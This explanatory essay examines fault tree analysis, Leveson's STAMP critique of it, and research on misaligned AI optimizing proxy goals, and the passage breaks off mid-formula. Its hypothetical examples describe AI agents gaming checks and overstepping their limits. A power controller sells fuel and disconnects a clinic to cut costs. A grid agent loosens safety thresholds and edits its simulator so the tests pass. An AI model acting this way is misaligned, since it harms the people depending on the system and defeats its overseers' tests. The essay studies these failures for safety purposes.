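# Catastrophe without component failure: the limits of fault trees for misaligned AI

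## Fault trees and misaligned AI systems: the basics

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how a system could produce a particular disaster and how likely that disaster is. The analyst writes the disaster at the top of a diagram and works downward, identifying what could cause each event, until every branch ends in something simple, such as a stuck valve or a flat battery. Logic symbols join the events, so the finished diagram can also be read as an equation. Engineers have used the method since the 1960s on missiles, aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear reactors.

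Regulators now expect companies that build advanced AI systems to make similar estimates. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code never defines these methods. Fault trees are an obvious but awkward candidate because people usually use them to analyze machines that fail when parts stop working. Much of the worry about AI concerns what researchers call misaligned systems, which work extremely well but pursue the wrong goal.

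### Building the tree

Each fault tree explains a single undesired outcome, called its *top event*. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) warns that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, while one that is too specific gives too narrow a view of the system. Its examples range from an airliner crash that kills several hundred people to a car that does not start when the driver turns the key. For the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, analysts drew only three trees, one of them for accidental ignition of the motor, and found that these led them to examine the whole weapon.

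The analyst writes the immediate causes of the top event beneath it and leaves more remote causes for later. If a doorbell stays silent when a visitor presses the button, for example, the immediate causes are a switch that makes no contact, a bell unit that does not respond to power, a weak battery or a broken wire. Corrosion on the switch contacts belongs one level further down. An analyst who jumps straight to the corrosion may never list the battery. The analyst then treats each immediate cause as a new top event and writes its immediate causes beneath it.

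Gates connect one level to the next. With an OR gate, the upper event happens if at least one of the events beneath it happens; an AND gate requires all of them. *Fault Tree for Safety*, Boeing's manual for its designers and engineers, gives a rule for choosing between them, which is to use an OR gate if the lower event would by itself cause the event above, and otherwise to find out what is necessary and sufficient to cause it and use an AND gate.

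Vesely and colleagues explain that events under an AND gate jointly cause the event above them, whereas each event under an OR gate is a more specific description of the event above it. For example, "valve closed through human error" is one way for the valve to be closed. If an event under an OR gate seems to cause the event above it, the analyst has probably left out an AND gate.

A branch stops at a *basic event*, a fault that the analyst chooses not to develop further. (Faults include parts that work at the wrong moment as well as parts that break.) When the aim is to calculate a probability, the handbook advises going down to component failures for which data can be obtained. An event that is basic in one tree can be the top event of another. The generator's manufacturer, for example, would put "generator fails" at the top of its tree, with worn bearings and bad welds at the bottom.

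The same decision determines what goes into the tree. Vesely and colleagues state that a fault tree includes only the faults that the analyst judged most credible, not every possible cause of its top event.

### Minimal cut sets

The handbook illustrates the AND gate with two diesel generators and a battery: a site loses all of its own direct-current power if all three fail. Suppose that the three also feed their current through one shared bus, a metal conductor, and that a short circuit on the bus cuts off everything. With made-up probabilities, each being the chance that the fault is present when the site needs power, the tree looks like this:

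```
All power is lost  [OR]
├── Shared bus shorts (0.0001)
└── All three sources fail  [AND]
    ├── Generator 1 fails (0.05)
    ├── Generator 2 fails (0.05)
    └── Battery fails (0.01)
```

A *minimal cut set* is a smallest set of basic events that together produce the top event. "Smallest" means that every member is needed: take one away, and the rest no longer suffice. To find the cut sets, the analyst starts at the top and replaces each gate with its inputs. Each OR gate adds alternatives, and each AND gate makes an alternative longer. If a plus sign stands for OR and a dot for AND, the tree above becomes

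Loss of power = S + (G1 · G2 · B)

where S is the short, G1 and G2 are the generator failures and B is the battery failure. There are two minimal cut sets. One contains only the short on the bus, and the other contains the failure of both generators and the battery. Before anyone has assigned a number, the list already exposes the weak point of the design. The site has three sources of power and one conductor whose fault defeats them all.

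Here the cut sets are visible at a glance. In a large tree the same basic event often turns up in several branches, and the analyst needs algebra to clear away the repetition. Vesely and colleagues work through a case in which a reactor receives water through a single valve (C is the event that it fails closed) from two pumps (A and B are their failures). Their tree puts the top event in a roundabout form:

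T = (A + B + C) · (C + A · B)

Multiplying this out and dropping repeated letters within a term gives A·C, A·B, B·C, C and A·B·C. Because C alone is sufficient, the longer terms that contain it are redundant, which leaves T = C + A · B. No water reaches the reactor if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail. Another analyst might draw the tree differently, but any logically equivalent tree has the same minimal cut sets.

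### Putting in the probabilities

Two rules carry the numbers from the bottom of the tree to the top. If the events in a cut set are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the chance of another, the probability of the whole set is the product of their probabilities. For the three power sources that gives

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000025

or one in 40,000. The short on the bus is a cut set by itself and keeps its probability of 0.0001.

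The other rule combines the cut sets. The exact probability that at least one of two independent events occurs is P(X) + P(Y) − P(X) × P(Y), where the subtraction removes the double counting of cases in which both occur. When the probabilities are small, that last term is tiny and analysts leave it out. This is the *rare-event approximation*. The example then gives

0.000025 + 0.0001 = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. Keeping the last term would change the answer to 0.0001249975. According to the handbook, the approximation generally stays within 10 per cent of the true value as long as the total is below 0.1, and any error makes the system look slightly worse than it is.

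The make-up of the total matters more to a designer than the total itself. Vesely and colleagues define the importance of a cut set as its share of the system's failure probability, which is 80 per cent for the bus. Adding a third, equally reliable generator would lower the total only from 0.000125 to about 0.000101, while halving the chance of a short would lower it to 0.000075.

Engineers get the inputs from tests and operating records. Suppose a standby generator breaks down at a constant rate λ of 0.0001 per hour, is tested every 1,000 hours (T), and nobody notices a failure between tests. The chance that the generator is dead climbs from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, so on average it is about λT/2, or 0.05. Other parts are better modelled with a fixed chance of failure each time they are called on. Human errors are harder to quantify. Boeing sampled the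 performance of crews in flight simulators, and its manual describes turning the results into numbers as slow and sometimes painful. Even a well-structured tree can have poor inputs. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) points out that the results depend heavily on the failure models of the basic events, which analysts define separately from the tree's structure.

Independence is the assumption most likely to go wrong. Suppose both generators burn fuel from one tank, and there is a 0.01 chance that the fuel is contaminated and stops them both. Contaminated fuel and a failed battery then form a new cut set with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which nearly doubles the total, from 0.000125 to about 0.000225. For trees whose cut sets all need two or more failures, Vesely and colleagues caution that hidden dependencies may push the true probability far above the calculated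 one. They would use the result from such a tree to compare designs, but would not trust it as an absolute figure.

### From missiles to reactors

By Boeing's account, Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived fault tree analysis in 1962, and its first success was on the Minuteman missile. Boeing then adapted it to aircraft, including the American supersonic transport. Jackson and colleagues place its origin in the nuclear industry, but according to Boeing's history, missile engineers were using it a decade before the first big reactor study. NASA was slower to adopt quantitative risk analysis. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount that an early estimate of the chance of getting Apollo astronauts to the moon and back was unacceptably low, which discouraged the agency from using such analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle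 Challenger in 1986.

A study of nuclear power made fault trees famous. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to show the public that serious reactor accidents were very unlikely, but it had no such accidents to count. It recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who proposed calculating the risk from chains of component failures. The work took three years, and the commission's successor as regulator, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

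Rasmussen's team combined event trees with fault trees. Each event tree started from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branched according to whether each safety system then worked. Fault trees gave the probability that a safety system would fail, based on data on pumps, pipes and valves and on errors by operators and maintenance crews. The method is attractive because it can estimate the probability of a failure that has never happened from data on smaller failures that have. The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors that the team expected by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance each year.

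Strong criticism of the calculations led the NRC to appoint an outside review in 1977. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short account by the agency's historian Tom Wellock, the reviewers praised the methodology but found some of the calculations indefensible, and they faulted the executive summary for a soothing tone that hid the uncertainty. The NRC disavowed the summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. Small coolant leaks and operator error contributed to it, and the original study had named both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Probabilistic risk assessment came back into favour, and the NRC went on to use it in licensing reviews, in new reactor designs and in deciding what research to fund.

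The study admitted that there was no way to prove it had considered every accident sequence that mattered, and this admission has held up better than the study's numbers. It judged an important omission unlikely because the location of the radioactive material in a plant and the physical processes that could release it were known.

### Wrong goals

Unlike pumps and generators, some AI systems pursue goals, at least in the sense that matters for safety. Describing how this can go badly requires a few terms.

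An *optimizer* is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on some objective. A route planner, for example, compares possible routes and returns the quickest. The objective is usually a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Travel time is a decent proxy for a good journey, but it fails when the quickest route runs down a flooded lane.

Developers choose an objective for a learning system and use it to score the system's behaviour during training. The trained system may pursue a different goal from the one they intended. The goal can go wrong either when the developers choose the objective or when the system learns from training.

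*Goal misspecification* means that the objective given to the system differs from what its designers or society want. For example, a company that wants its customers' problems solved might pay call centre staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour. The staff learn to end calls quickly, which raises the count without solving the problems. Software trained on the same count could learn to do the same, and the service would get worse as the software got better at raising its score.

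*Goal misgeneralisation* means that the training objective was adequate but the system learned a different goal, which shows only in new situations. For example, a new pupil has to find the mathematics room each morning. She notices that a tall boy with a green bag always goes there, so she follows him and is never late. Her teachers' objective, being in the right room on time, was correct, and she meets it for a whole term. Then the boy changes classes, and she follows him just as reliably to a chemistry lesson. A better measure would have helped the call centre but not the pupil, whose teachers could have found the problem only by watching her on a day when the boy was away.

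Both are cases of a *wrong goal*. How much harm a wrong goal does depends on the system's *reach*, which is how far its capabilities and permissions let it change the world. A program that can only hang up on callers will annoy them, but the same program with write access to the complaints database can mark every open case as resolved.

Suppose an AI system with the wrong goal controls the power supply in the tree above. Its developers score it on running costs. Running the generators burns fuel and using the battery wears it out, so during a lull the system switches off the generators and disconnects the battery. The site loses power, which is the top event, but an inspection would find all the equipment in working order. Both generators would have started on command, the battery is fully charged, and the bus never shorted.

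An analyst could easily add a fifth basic event, "controller has a wrong goal", beside the short on the bus. But no test record gives a failure rate for it, and the label doesn't specify what the controller would do. Jackson and colleagues argue that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify and specify in advance the ways a system may fail. They judge this a poor fit for AI systems in open-ended environments unless the methods change considerably. Where does a competent system with a wrong goal belong in such a tree?

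## The argument that accidents can happen with nothing broken

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has spent decades studying accidents like a power cut at a site where every machine works. Her cases are mostly spacecraft, aircraft and chemical plants that run on ordinary software. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) recalls that by about 2000 she had become discouraged because engineers' diligent safety analyses did not seem to have much effect on accidents. She concluded that the assumptions behind the methods, including fault tree analysis, no longer suited the machines being analysed.

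### Chains of failures and wrong requirements

Any method for preventing accidents relies on some idea of what causes them. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) starts with the usual idea, a chain of events in which one failure causes another until somebody gets hurt. Fault trees trace such chains backward from the accident. If accidents happen this way, engineers can prevent them by breaking the chain, for instance with stronger or spare parts. Leveson accepts that this works well for physical parts and fairly simple systems.

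Software fits poorly into an account of accidents based on component failure. Leveson describes it as the design of a machine without the machine. Engineers once built an autopilot out of physical parts, but now they write instructions that make a general-purpose computer act as one. The computer can burn out, but the instructions do not wear out, so she calls the boxes marked "Software Fails" in many fault trees useless and misleading. She goes further in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), writing that software does not fail unless the hardware underneath it does, and that it causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a system where that behaviour is unsafe.

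Taken literally, this is too strong, because programmers also make mistakes, and then the program does something nobody intended. Leveson answers that such mistakes cause few serious accidents. Most of the problems start earlier, in the *requirements*, the written statement of what the program has to do. An expert on autopilots decides how one should behave and passes the decision to a programmer who knows much less about them. If the expert leaves out a condition, the programmer can follow the requirements exactly and still produce a dangerous program.

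A chemical plant in England had an accident of this type. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water to a reactor. The programmers had instructions that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, when the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, a sensor signalled that the oil in a gearbox was low. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Nobody had told the programmers that the water valve must open before the catalyst valve, and they apparently thought the order did not matter.

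Leveson states that problems with requirements account for nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the preceding twenty years, though she describes part of the support for this as anecdotal. Her numerical evidence is a study by Robyn Lutz of 387 software errors that testers found on the Voyager and Galileo space probes. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came mostly from requirements that did not match what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. But engineers found these errors late, while testing the assembled system, and by then the programmers had presumably caught many slips in their own code. The study is therefore good evidence about which dangerous errors survive until late in a project, but weaker evidence about what causes accidents in general.

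### Reliability and safety

If a system can do harm while meeting its requirements, making it meet them more reliably will not make it safe. In Leveson's definitions, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as specified by its requirements. Reliability is the probability that it meets those requirements over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. When a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

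A chemical plant that meets its production schedule while leaking poison into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. A gas heater that goes out every windy night is unreliable, but it is safe if a valve shuts off the gas whenever the flame goes out. People can also be unreliable but safe. Leveson notes that operators have prevented accidents by ignoring a prescribed procedure, and that the operators at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident by following the procedures they were given.

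Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does, the pressure is higher and the damage is greater. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. This is correct, but reliability is still a large part of safety for a car's brakes or a reactor's pumps, and her 2026 paper acknowledges that component failures continue to cause accidents.

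Her argument matters most for redundancy, the practice of adding spare parts. A second generator helps as long as its faults are independent of the first one's. Two computers running the same program do not protect against a wrong requirement, because any situation that leads one to give a dangerous command will lead the other to give it too. A separate version written by a second team does not help either if both teams work from the same faulty requirements.

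Redundancy can also introduce new problems. Leveson cites an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software to protect against software errors. In flight tests, the control software worked perfectly, and every software problem came from the much more complex system added to manage the two versions.

### The Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The lander was supposed to descend to the surface on its engines. When sensors in its legs signaled contact with the ground, the onboard software would shut the engines off.

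The lander sent no data from its descent, so investigators had to reconstruct what happened. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board and published its findings as *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The board found compelling evidence that the engines had shut down too early. The board could not rule out other explanations, such as ground too rough for the lander's design or a loss of control during the descent, according to the summary in SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

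In the most probable account, the legs swung out at a height of about 4.8 kilometres, and their movement made the sensors give a brief false signal. The software accepted any signal that lasted two consecutive readings, so it recorded a touchdown. It still held that record when the lander was about 40 metres up, where it began to act on touchdown signals and stopped the engines. Spaceflight Now reported that the lander would have hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour.

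Leveson goes through the parts in turn. The noise from the legs was normal and expected, so the legs had not failed. The software stopped the engines on receiving a signal that, as its programmers had been told, meant the lander was down. The engines stopped on command. She calls this a *component-interaction accident*, one that arises from the way parts affect each other and not from the failure of any of them. (In 2004 she used the sociologist Charles Perrow's term, "system accident".)

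NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), an entry in the agency's collection of lessons learned, records that engineers already knew about the false signals. But neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for anyone to verify that the software was immune to them. After a test in which the legs deployed, the engineers corrected some wiring but did not repeat the full test, which might have revealed the problem.

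Newspapers described the loss differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, for example, attributed it to a "software flaw". The software met the written requirements given to the programmers, but it did not keep the engines running until the lander was on the ground, as the mission needed. Leveson's statement that nothing failed therefore depends on her defining failure by the written requirements. Engineers ordinarily define it this way, which has the practical benefit of directing the repair to the people who wrote the requirements.

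NASA used fault trees on this mission. Three weeks before the landing, its *Mars Climate Orbiter Failure Board Releases Report* (1999) listed "detailed fault tree analyses for pending mission events" among the agency's preparations. The announcement gave no details, so we can't tell from it whether an analyst considered a false touchdown signal. The lander was lost despite these analyses, but that does not show that no fault tree could have saved it.

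### STAMP: accidents as a loss of control

Leveson proposes a different model of what causes accidents, *STAMP* (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its basic unit is a constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy to stay safe. In the English plant, the constraint was that cooling water must be flowing whenever catalyst enters the reactor. An accident happens when the system does not enforce a necessary constraint. A broken part is one way this can happen. In the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the constraint was that hot gas must not escape through a joint in the booster rocket, and a seal did not hold it in.

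Enforcement takes place in control loops. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to the process that it controls and receives feedback from sensors. Leveson lists four things that any controller needs:

- a goal, such as keeping a tank below a certain pressure
- some means of changing the state of the process
- a model of the process
- a way to find out what state the process is in

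The third is her *process model*. A thermostat's may be a single number, while an air traffic controller's is a complicated mental picture of many aircraft. A controller can do damage even with sound equipment if its process model no longer matches the process. The lander's software had an incorrect record of whether the spacecraft was on the ground.

People's models go wrong in the same way. In 2014 a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded as operators were restarting it after maintenance. They were warming the reactors with a liquid called ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once shown this, but the composition of the pellets had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The liquid and the pellets reacted and produced gas. A protection system then closed to keep liquid out of the flare,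 which burns off waste gas, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. Leveson points out that the protective equipment had worked as designed up to that moment.

Control loops are also arranged in levels. Operators control the plant, managers control the operators through training and procedures, and regulators control the company through rules and inspections. Each level depends on feedback from the one below. At Moerdijk the operators had written their own start-up instructions without the necessary experience, no safety engineer had reviewed them, and the regulator's inspections mainly checked whether the company had the right documents. The Mars missions had problems at these levels too, and the outside panel that investigated them estimated that they were underfunded by about 30 per cent. A shortage of money is easy to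 place in a STAMP diagram, where it weakens the controls below it, but hard to represent as an event in a fault tree.

Leveson's model, STAMP, has two drawbacks. She defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints instead of by the probability of failures, so STAMP produces no figure to compare with a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt. Also, an investigator can name some constraint that nobody enforced after any accident, so STAMP's ability to describe past disasters is weak evidence for it. The better test is whether it helps engineers find the missing constraint before an accident, which is what STPA, the hazard analysis method she built on it, is meant to do.

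### Faults that are not failures

In their 1981 handbook, Vesely and colleagues reject the idea that fault trees presume broken parts. They define a *failure* much as Leveson does. A relay that does not close when it receives a voltage has failed. If the relay closes at the wrong moment because another part sent the voltage too soon, it has worked correctly, but the circuit may still end up in a dangerous state. They call this a *fault*, a broader category that includes all failures.

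Their next example is a drawbridge that opens for ships. One leaf suddenly flips up a few feet because the attendant gave the command at the wrong time. The bridge has not failed, because it opened on command as it was supposed to. In their last example, nobody makes a mistake. Early in the American Civil War, General Beauregard sent an officer a message by mounted messenger, then an amended message by a second rider, and later a further amendment by a third. All three arrived, but in the wrong order, and this harmed his side in the battle.

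These examples lead to the rule that when a component is in an undesired state, the analyst has to look for three types of fault beneath it in the tree. A *primary fault* occurs under conditions the component was built for, as when a tank with a bad weld bursts below its rated pressure. A *secondary fault* occurs under conditions beyond its design, as when a sound tank bursts because the pressure is too high. In a *command fault*, the component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place, as when an arming device in a warhead closes early because another device sent a mistaken signal.

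Vesely and colleagues also set out a No Miracles rule, under which the analyst must assume that a component works normally if its normal working would carry a dangerous sequence forward. The analyst may not count on a lucky breakdown to interrupt the accident. The rule therefore requires the analyst to follow the harm that working parts can do as well as the harm from broken ones.

With these ideas, an analyst can draw the Mars Polar Lander's most probable accident as a fault tree:

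```
Engines stop before the lander reaches the ground  [OR]
├── Engines break down (primary or secondary fault)
└── Software stops them too early (command fault)  [AND]
    ├── Leg sensors give a false signal as the legs swing out
    ├── The signal lasts for two readings
    └── Software keeps touchdown signals from high altitude
```

None of the three events at the bottom is a broken part. The false signal is normal behaviour, and fault trees have a house-shaped symbol for events that analysts expect and that are not faults in themselves. The last line describes the design, which has no failure rate. It is true on every flight with that software, so its probability is 1. The probability of this branch is therefore the chance that a signal from the legs lasts for two readings, and an engineer who saw that on paper would have fixed the software.

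Vesely and colleagues wrote all this more than twenty years before Leveson's 2004 paper, and practitioners can use it to reply to her. They can add that the handbook defines a system by the interactions among its parts and repeatedly warns that the whole differs from their sum. The faults it considers can include human errors and any other relevant events. It even suggests that the boxes in one of its diagrams of linked components could stand for the chain of command in a corporation.

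The same handbook also gives Leveson some support. In its description of how to finish a tree, the analyst continues downward until reaching "basic component failures of one sort or another". Command faults are intermediate steps, and the analyst continues past them until finding a broken component or a human error. This is easy in the bridge example, where the analyst can trace the fault to the attendant. In the messenger example, the analyst finds only that one rider was faster than another, and Vesely and colleagues do not draw a tree for that case.

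### What is left of the critique

Leveson's criticism is mostly wrong as a claim about what a fault tree can represent, but she does not always make that claim. In her book she says that fault trees are inadequate "if they focus on component failure". Her 2026 paper presents STAMP as an extension of the traditional assumptions, which it calls incomplete. The 2004 paper is more radical, since it replaces the event with the constraint as the basic concept. Her criticism of how analysts find their events, and of the data they have for them, holds up across all three versions.

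An Air Force accident in her book shows the difference. A system had a relief valve to protect it against excess pressure, and a backup valve that the operator could open if the first did not open. The operator commanded the first valve to open and the indicator lights came on, but the valve stayed shut. The designers had wired the lights to show that power had reached the valve, not that the valve had moved. The operator saw no reason to use the backup, and the system exploded.

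Analysts had assessed this design at length and had correctly found it very unlikely that both valves would stick. Suppose that each sticks once in every 1,000 attempts. Two independent valves then both stick once in a million. But let V1 and V2 be the events that the first and second valves stick, and let W be the event that the lights come on while the first valve is shut. If the operator trusts the lights, the explosion occurs when

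T = V1 · (V2 + W)

With the lights wired as they were, W is certain whenever the operator tries to open a stuck valve, so T reduces to V1. The true chance of an explosion is one in 1,000, a thousand times the estimate, and the backup valve adds no protection. Fault tree notation can easily represent this case. An analyst who applied the rule about command faults would have asked why the second valve might never receive a command, but would still have had to find out how the light was wired to answer the question.

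Vesely and colleagues acknowledge that a tree includes only the faults that its author finds credible. At Moerdijk the designers, operators and hazard analysts all believed that the dangerous reaction was impossible, so even a careful tree would have omitted it. A STAMP analysis could easily have missed it too, but it makes the analyst write down what each controller assumes and ask how that could be wrong. At Moerdijk, one of the answers was that the pellets had changed.

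Data is also lacking, because no operating record covers a condition that somebody forgot to write down. Leveson thinks it would be a mistake to try to quantify such an omission, because anyone who knows enough about a design error to measure it should fix it instead. She is right about errors that engineers have found, but regulators have to decide whether to license a plant whose remaining errors nobody has found, and a risk estimate that leaves those errors out will be too low. She also says that attempts to extend the older techniques to software have not succeeded in practice, although nuclear and car engineers do include software in fault trees.

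Part of her objection concerns the notation itself. The events in a fault tree either happen or do not, and causes run only from the bottom of the tree to the top. Vesely and colleagues admit that even a valve that opens partway is awkward to model. A controller that keeps adjusting its commands in response to feedback is more awkward still, as is a safety margin that shrinks over years.

The chemical plant at Bhopal, India, had lost its margin in this way before it released poisonous gas in 1984 that killed at least 2,000 people. To save money, the managers had turned off the refrigeration meant to keep the chemical at or below 5 °C. The chemical then sat at nearly 20 °C, so they raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11 °C to 20 °C. A water curtain meant to knock down escaping gas reached 50 feet at most, but the gas came out of a stack 108 feet high. Leveson argues that a standard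 assessment would probably have treated these weaknesses as independent and multiplied their probabilities into something negligible. A good analyst could avoid that by adding cost cutting to the tree as a shared cause, just as contaminated fuel can be a shared cause of two generators failing. The tree would then describe the plant as it stood on the night of the accident, but it would not show how one cost-cutting measure led to the next.

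The power site with the cost-cutting controller has neither difficulty, and its tree is easy to draw. Each generator and the battery can stop supplying power through a primary, a secondary or a command fault. All three command faults come from the same controller, so "controller switches off every source" is a minimal cut set with one member, like the short on the shared bus. An engineer who saw it would look for the missing requirement and find that nobody had told the controller to keep at least one source connected. On the Mars Polar Lander, the missing rule was to discard touchdown signals from high altitude, and adding it would have prevented that particular accident. The site's developers can add their rule just as quickly, but the controller will then search for the cheapest way to run the site within that rule.

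## How pursuing a wrong goal does damage while every part works

Even if the controller at the power site has to keep one source connected, it can save money by never recharging the battery or by not ordering fuel. Each new rule prevents one way of saving money, but others remain because money, fuel and equipment can serve more than one purpose. The controller has to take resources from somewhere to raise its score, and the score doesn't fall when it takes them from something the score omits.

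Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned this observation into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). Their model describes the world by a list of attributes that people always want more of, such as cheap power and a secure supply. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once, and each has a lowest possible level. A machine receives a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and it changes the world until it cannot raise the proxy any further.

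If the machine settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its floor, however much people care about it. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, with functions that keep the arithmetic simple. Let x be the money that the controller saves, and let y be the security of the power supply for the people who depend on the site. The true value to those people is

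U = (1 − e^−x) + (1 − e^−y)

Each bracket rises steeply at first, then levels off just under 1, so extra savings or security matter less when there is already plenty. Below zero, each further unit lowers the bracket about 2.7 times as much as the one before. The site has 10 units of resources to divide, so x + y = 10. The controller's proxy is x.

How low y can go depends on what the controller can do. If it can only operate the switches, it can bring y down to 0, where no backup is standing by. If it can also sell the fuel in the tanks, y can fall to −3. If it can disconnect customers who cost more to supply than they pay, such as a clinic at the end of a long line, y can fall to −5.

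| What the controller can do | x (the proxy) | y | True value U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (resources split evenly) | 5 | 5 | 1.99 |
| Operate the switches | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Also sell the fuel | 13 | −3 | about −18 |
| Also disconnect customers | 15 | −5 | about −146 |

The even split is the best the budget allows. As x goes from 10 to 15, the extra savings raise U by less than 0.00005, while the loss of security lowers it by about 147. The proxy has tripled since the start, and every component test passes. The meter reports savings correctly, and the generators start whenever a technician fuels them and presses the button. The controller finds the highest x it can reach, as its developers built it to do.

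The sizes of the losses reflect only the choice of function, but the pattern is more general. It includes a misleading early stage. Suppose the site starts at x = 2 and y = 5, with three units of resources unspent. Raising x to 5 uses up the spare units and lifts U from 1.86 to 1.99, so anyone watching would conclude that the proxy works. To raise x further, the controller has to take from y, and U is back to about 1.86 by x = 8.

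Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, true value rises for a while and then falls below its starting point.

### When the loss is certain

An omitted attribute at its lowest level may be harmless if that level is high, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem adds conditions. True value, the proxy and the resource constraint must be continuous and increase with each attribute they depend on. The optimizer must also push the proxy to its maximum, or upward without limit if it has no maximum.

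The central condition is that, for every level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true value of at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any one direction either breaks the constraint or brings the true value below u.

Under these conditions, for any proxy that omits at least one attribute and any level u, however low, each omitted attribute has a threshold. If the attribute's floor lies below that threshold, optimizing the proxy eventually brings the true value down to u or lower. Conversely, if compactness fails, the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

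The invented example meets the conditions because the benefit of one more unit of savings or security shrinks toward zero while its cost in resources stays the same. For u = −100, the threshold for y is about −4.6. A controller that can sell the fuel but cannot disconnect anyone therefore cannot do that much damage. The theorem treats the floor as a fact about the world, but at a real site the controller's permissions help set it.

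The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it alone does not imply any harm. In one of Neth's examples, true value is the sum of two attributes, and a machine that maximizes only one of them raises the total from 4 to about 4.25. The other attribute cannot fall below zero, which is a high enough floor to protect people. The condition is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a worst possible level. If U could never fall below −1, the theorem would not apply to the power site, yet the controller would still sell the fuel and disconnect the clinic. Neth also notes that the result concerns the long run and gives no rate, so an operator cannot use it to predict whether the decline will take an hour or a century.

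Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two changes that remove the guarantee of harm. If the machine holds constant every attribute the proxy omits, any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but this is difficult without a complete list of those attributes. Alternatively, people can keep replacing the proxy with one that counts whatever they currently care about most. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with the replacement.

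### Errors that leave nothing out

Adding more attributes to the proxy does not solve the problem either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that include everything people care about but weigh it differently. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives meals enough weight, it will buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The outcome is at least efficient, in that no attribute could be improved without worsening another.

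Cross and colleagues also consider a looser kind of error, in which the agent's goal matches people's values almost everywhere. An agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains collide, at 0. Suppose the agent's goal agrees on the first three but gives the collision a value of 1, so the agent will choose the collision. They prove that, in worlds that vary continuously, a proxy goal of this type exists however small an error the developers tolerate. They construct it by adding a very thin spike in value at the worst possible state. A test that samples states at random will almost certainly miss the spike, but an optimizer searches for such high points.

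The proof shows only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is not natural and that they have no estimate of how often training would produce anything like it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes errors that score a bad output above the best one, which can lead to reward hacking, from errors that give a bad output only a middling score, which may just slow learning.

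Small errors in a goal can also come from good intentions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that receives a slight reward for reaching a useful intermediate step. In the paper's main example, going on to the real goal leads to a long stretch with little reward, so the agent gets more reward on average by staying at the intermediate step forever. Rewarding the power site's controller a little for each full fuel tank could have a similar effect, since the tanks stay full if the generators never run.

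In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much developers would have to tell a very capable agent about their preferences before it could safely maximize a fixed objective based on outcomes. They imagine an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages and the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator to keep the tests passing. An agent that acted at random would probably do little harm, because it takes skill to get such a change accepted.

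Their theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the objective must contain about people's preferences:

information ≥ (1 / p) × D(s, r)

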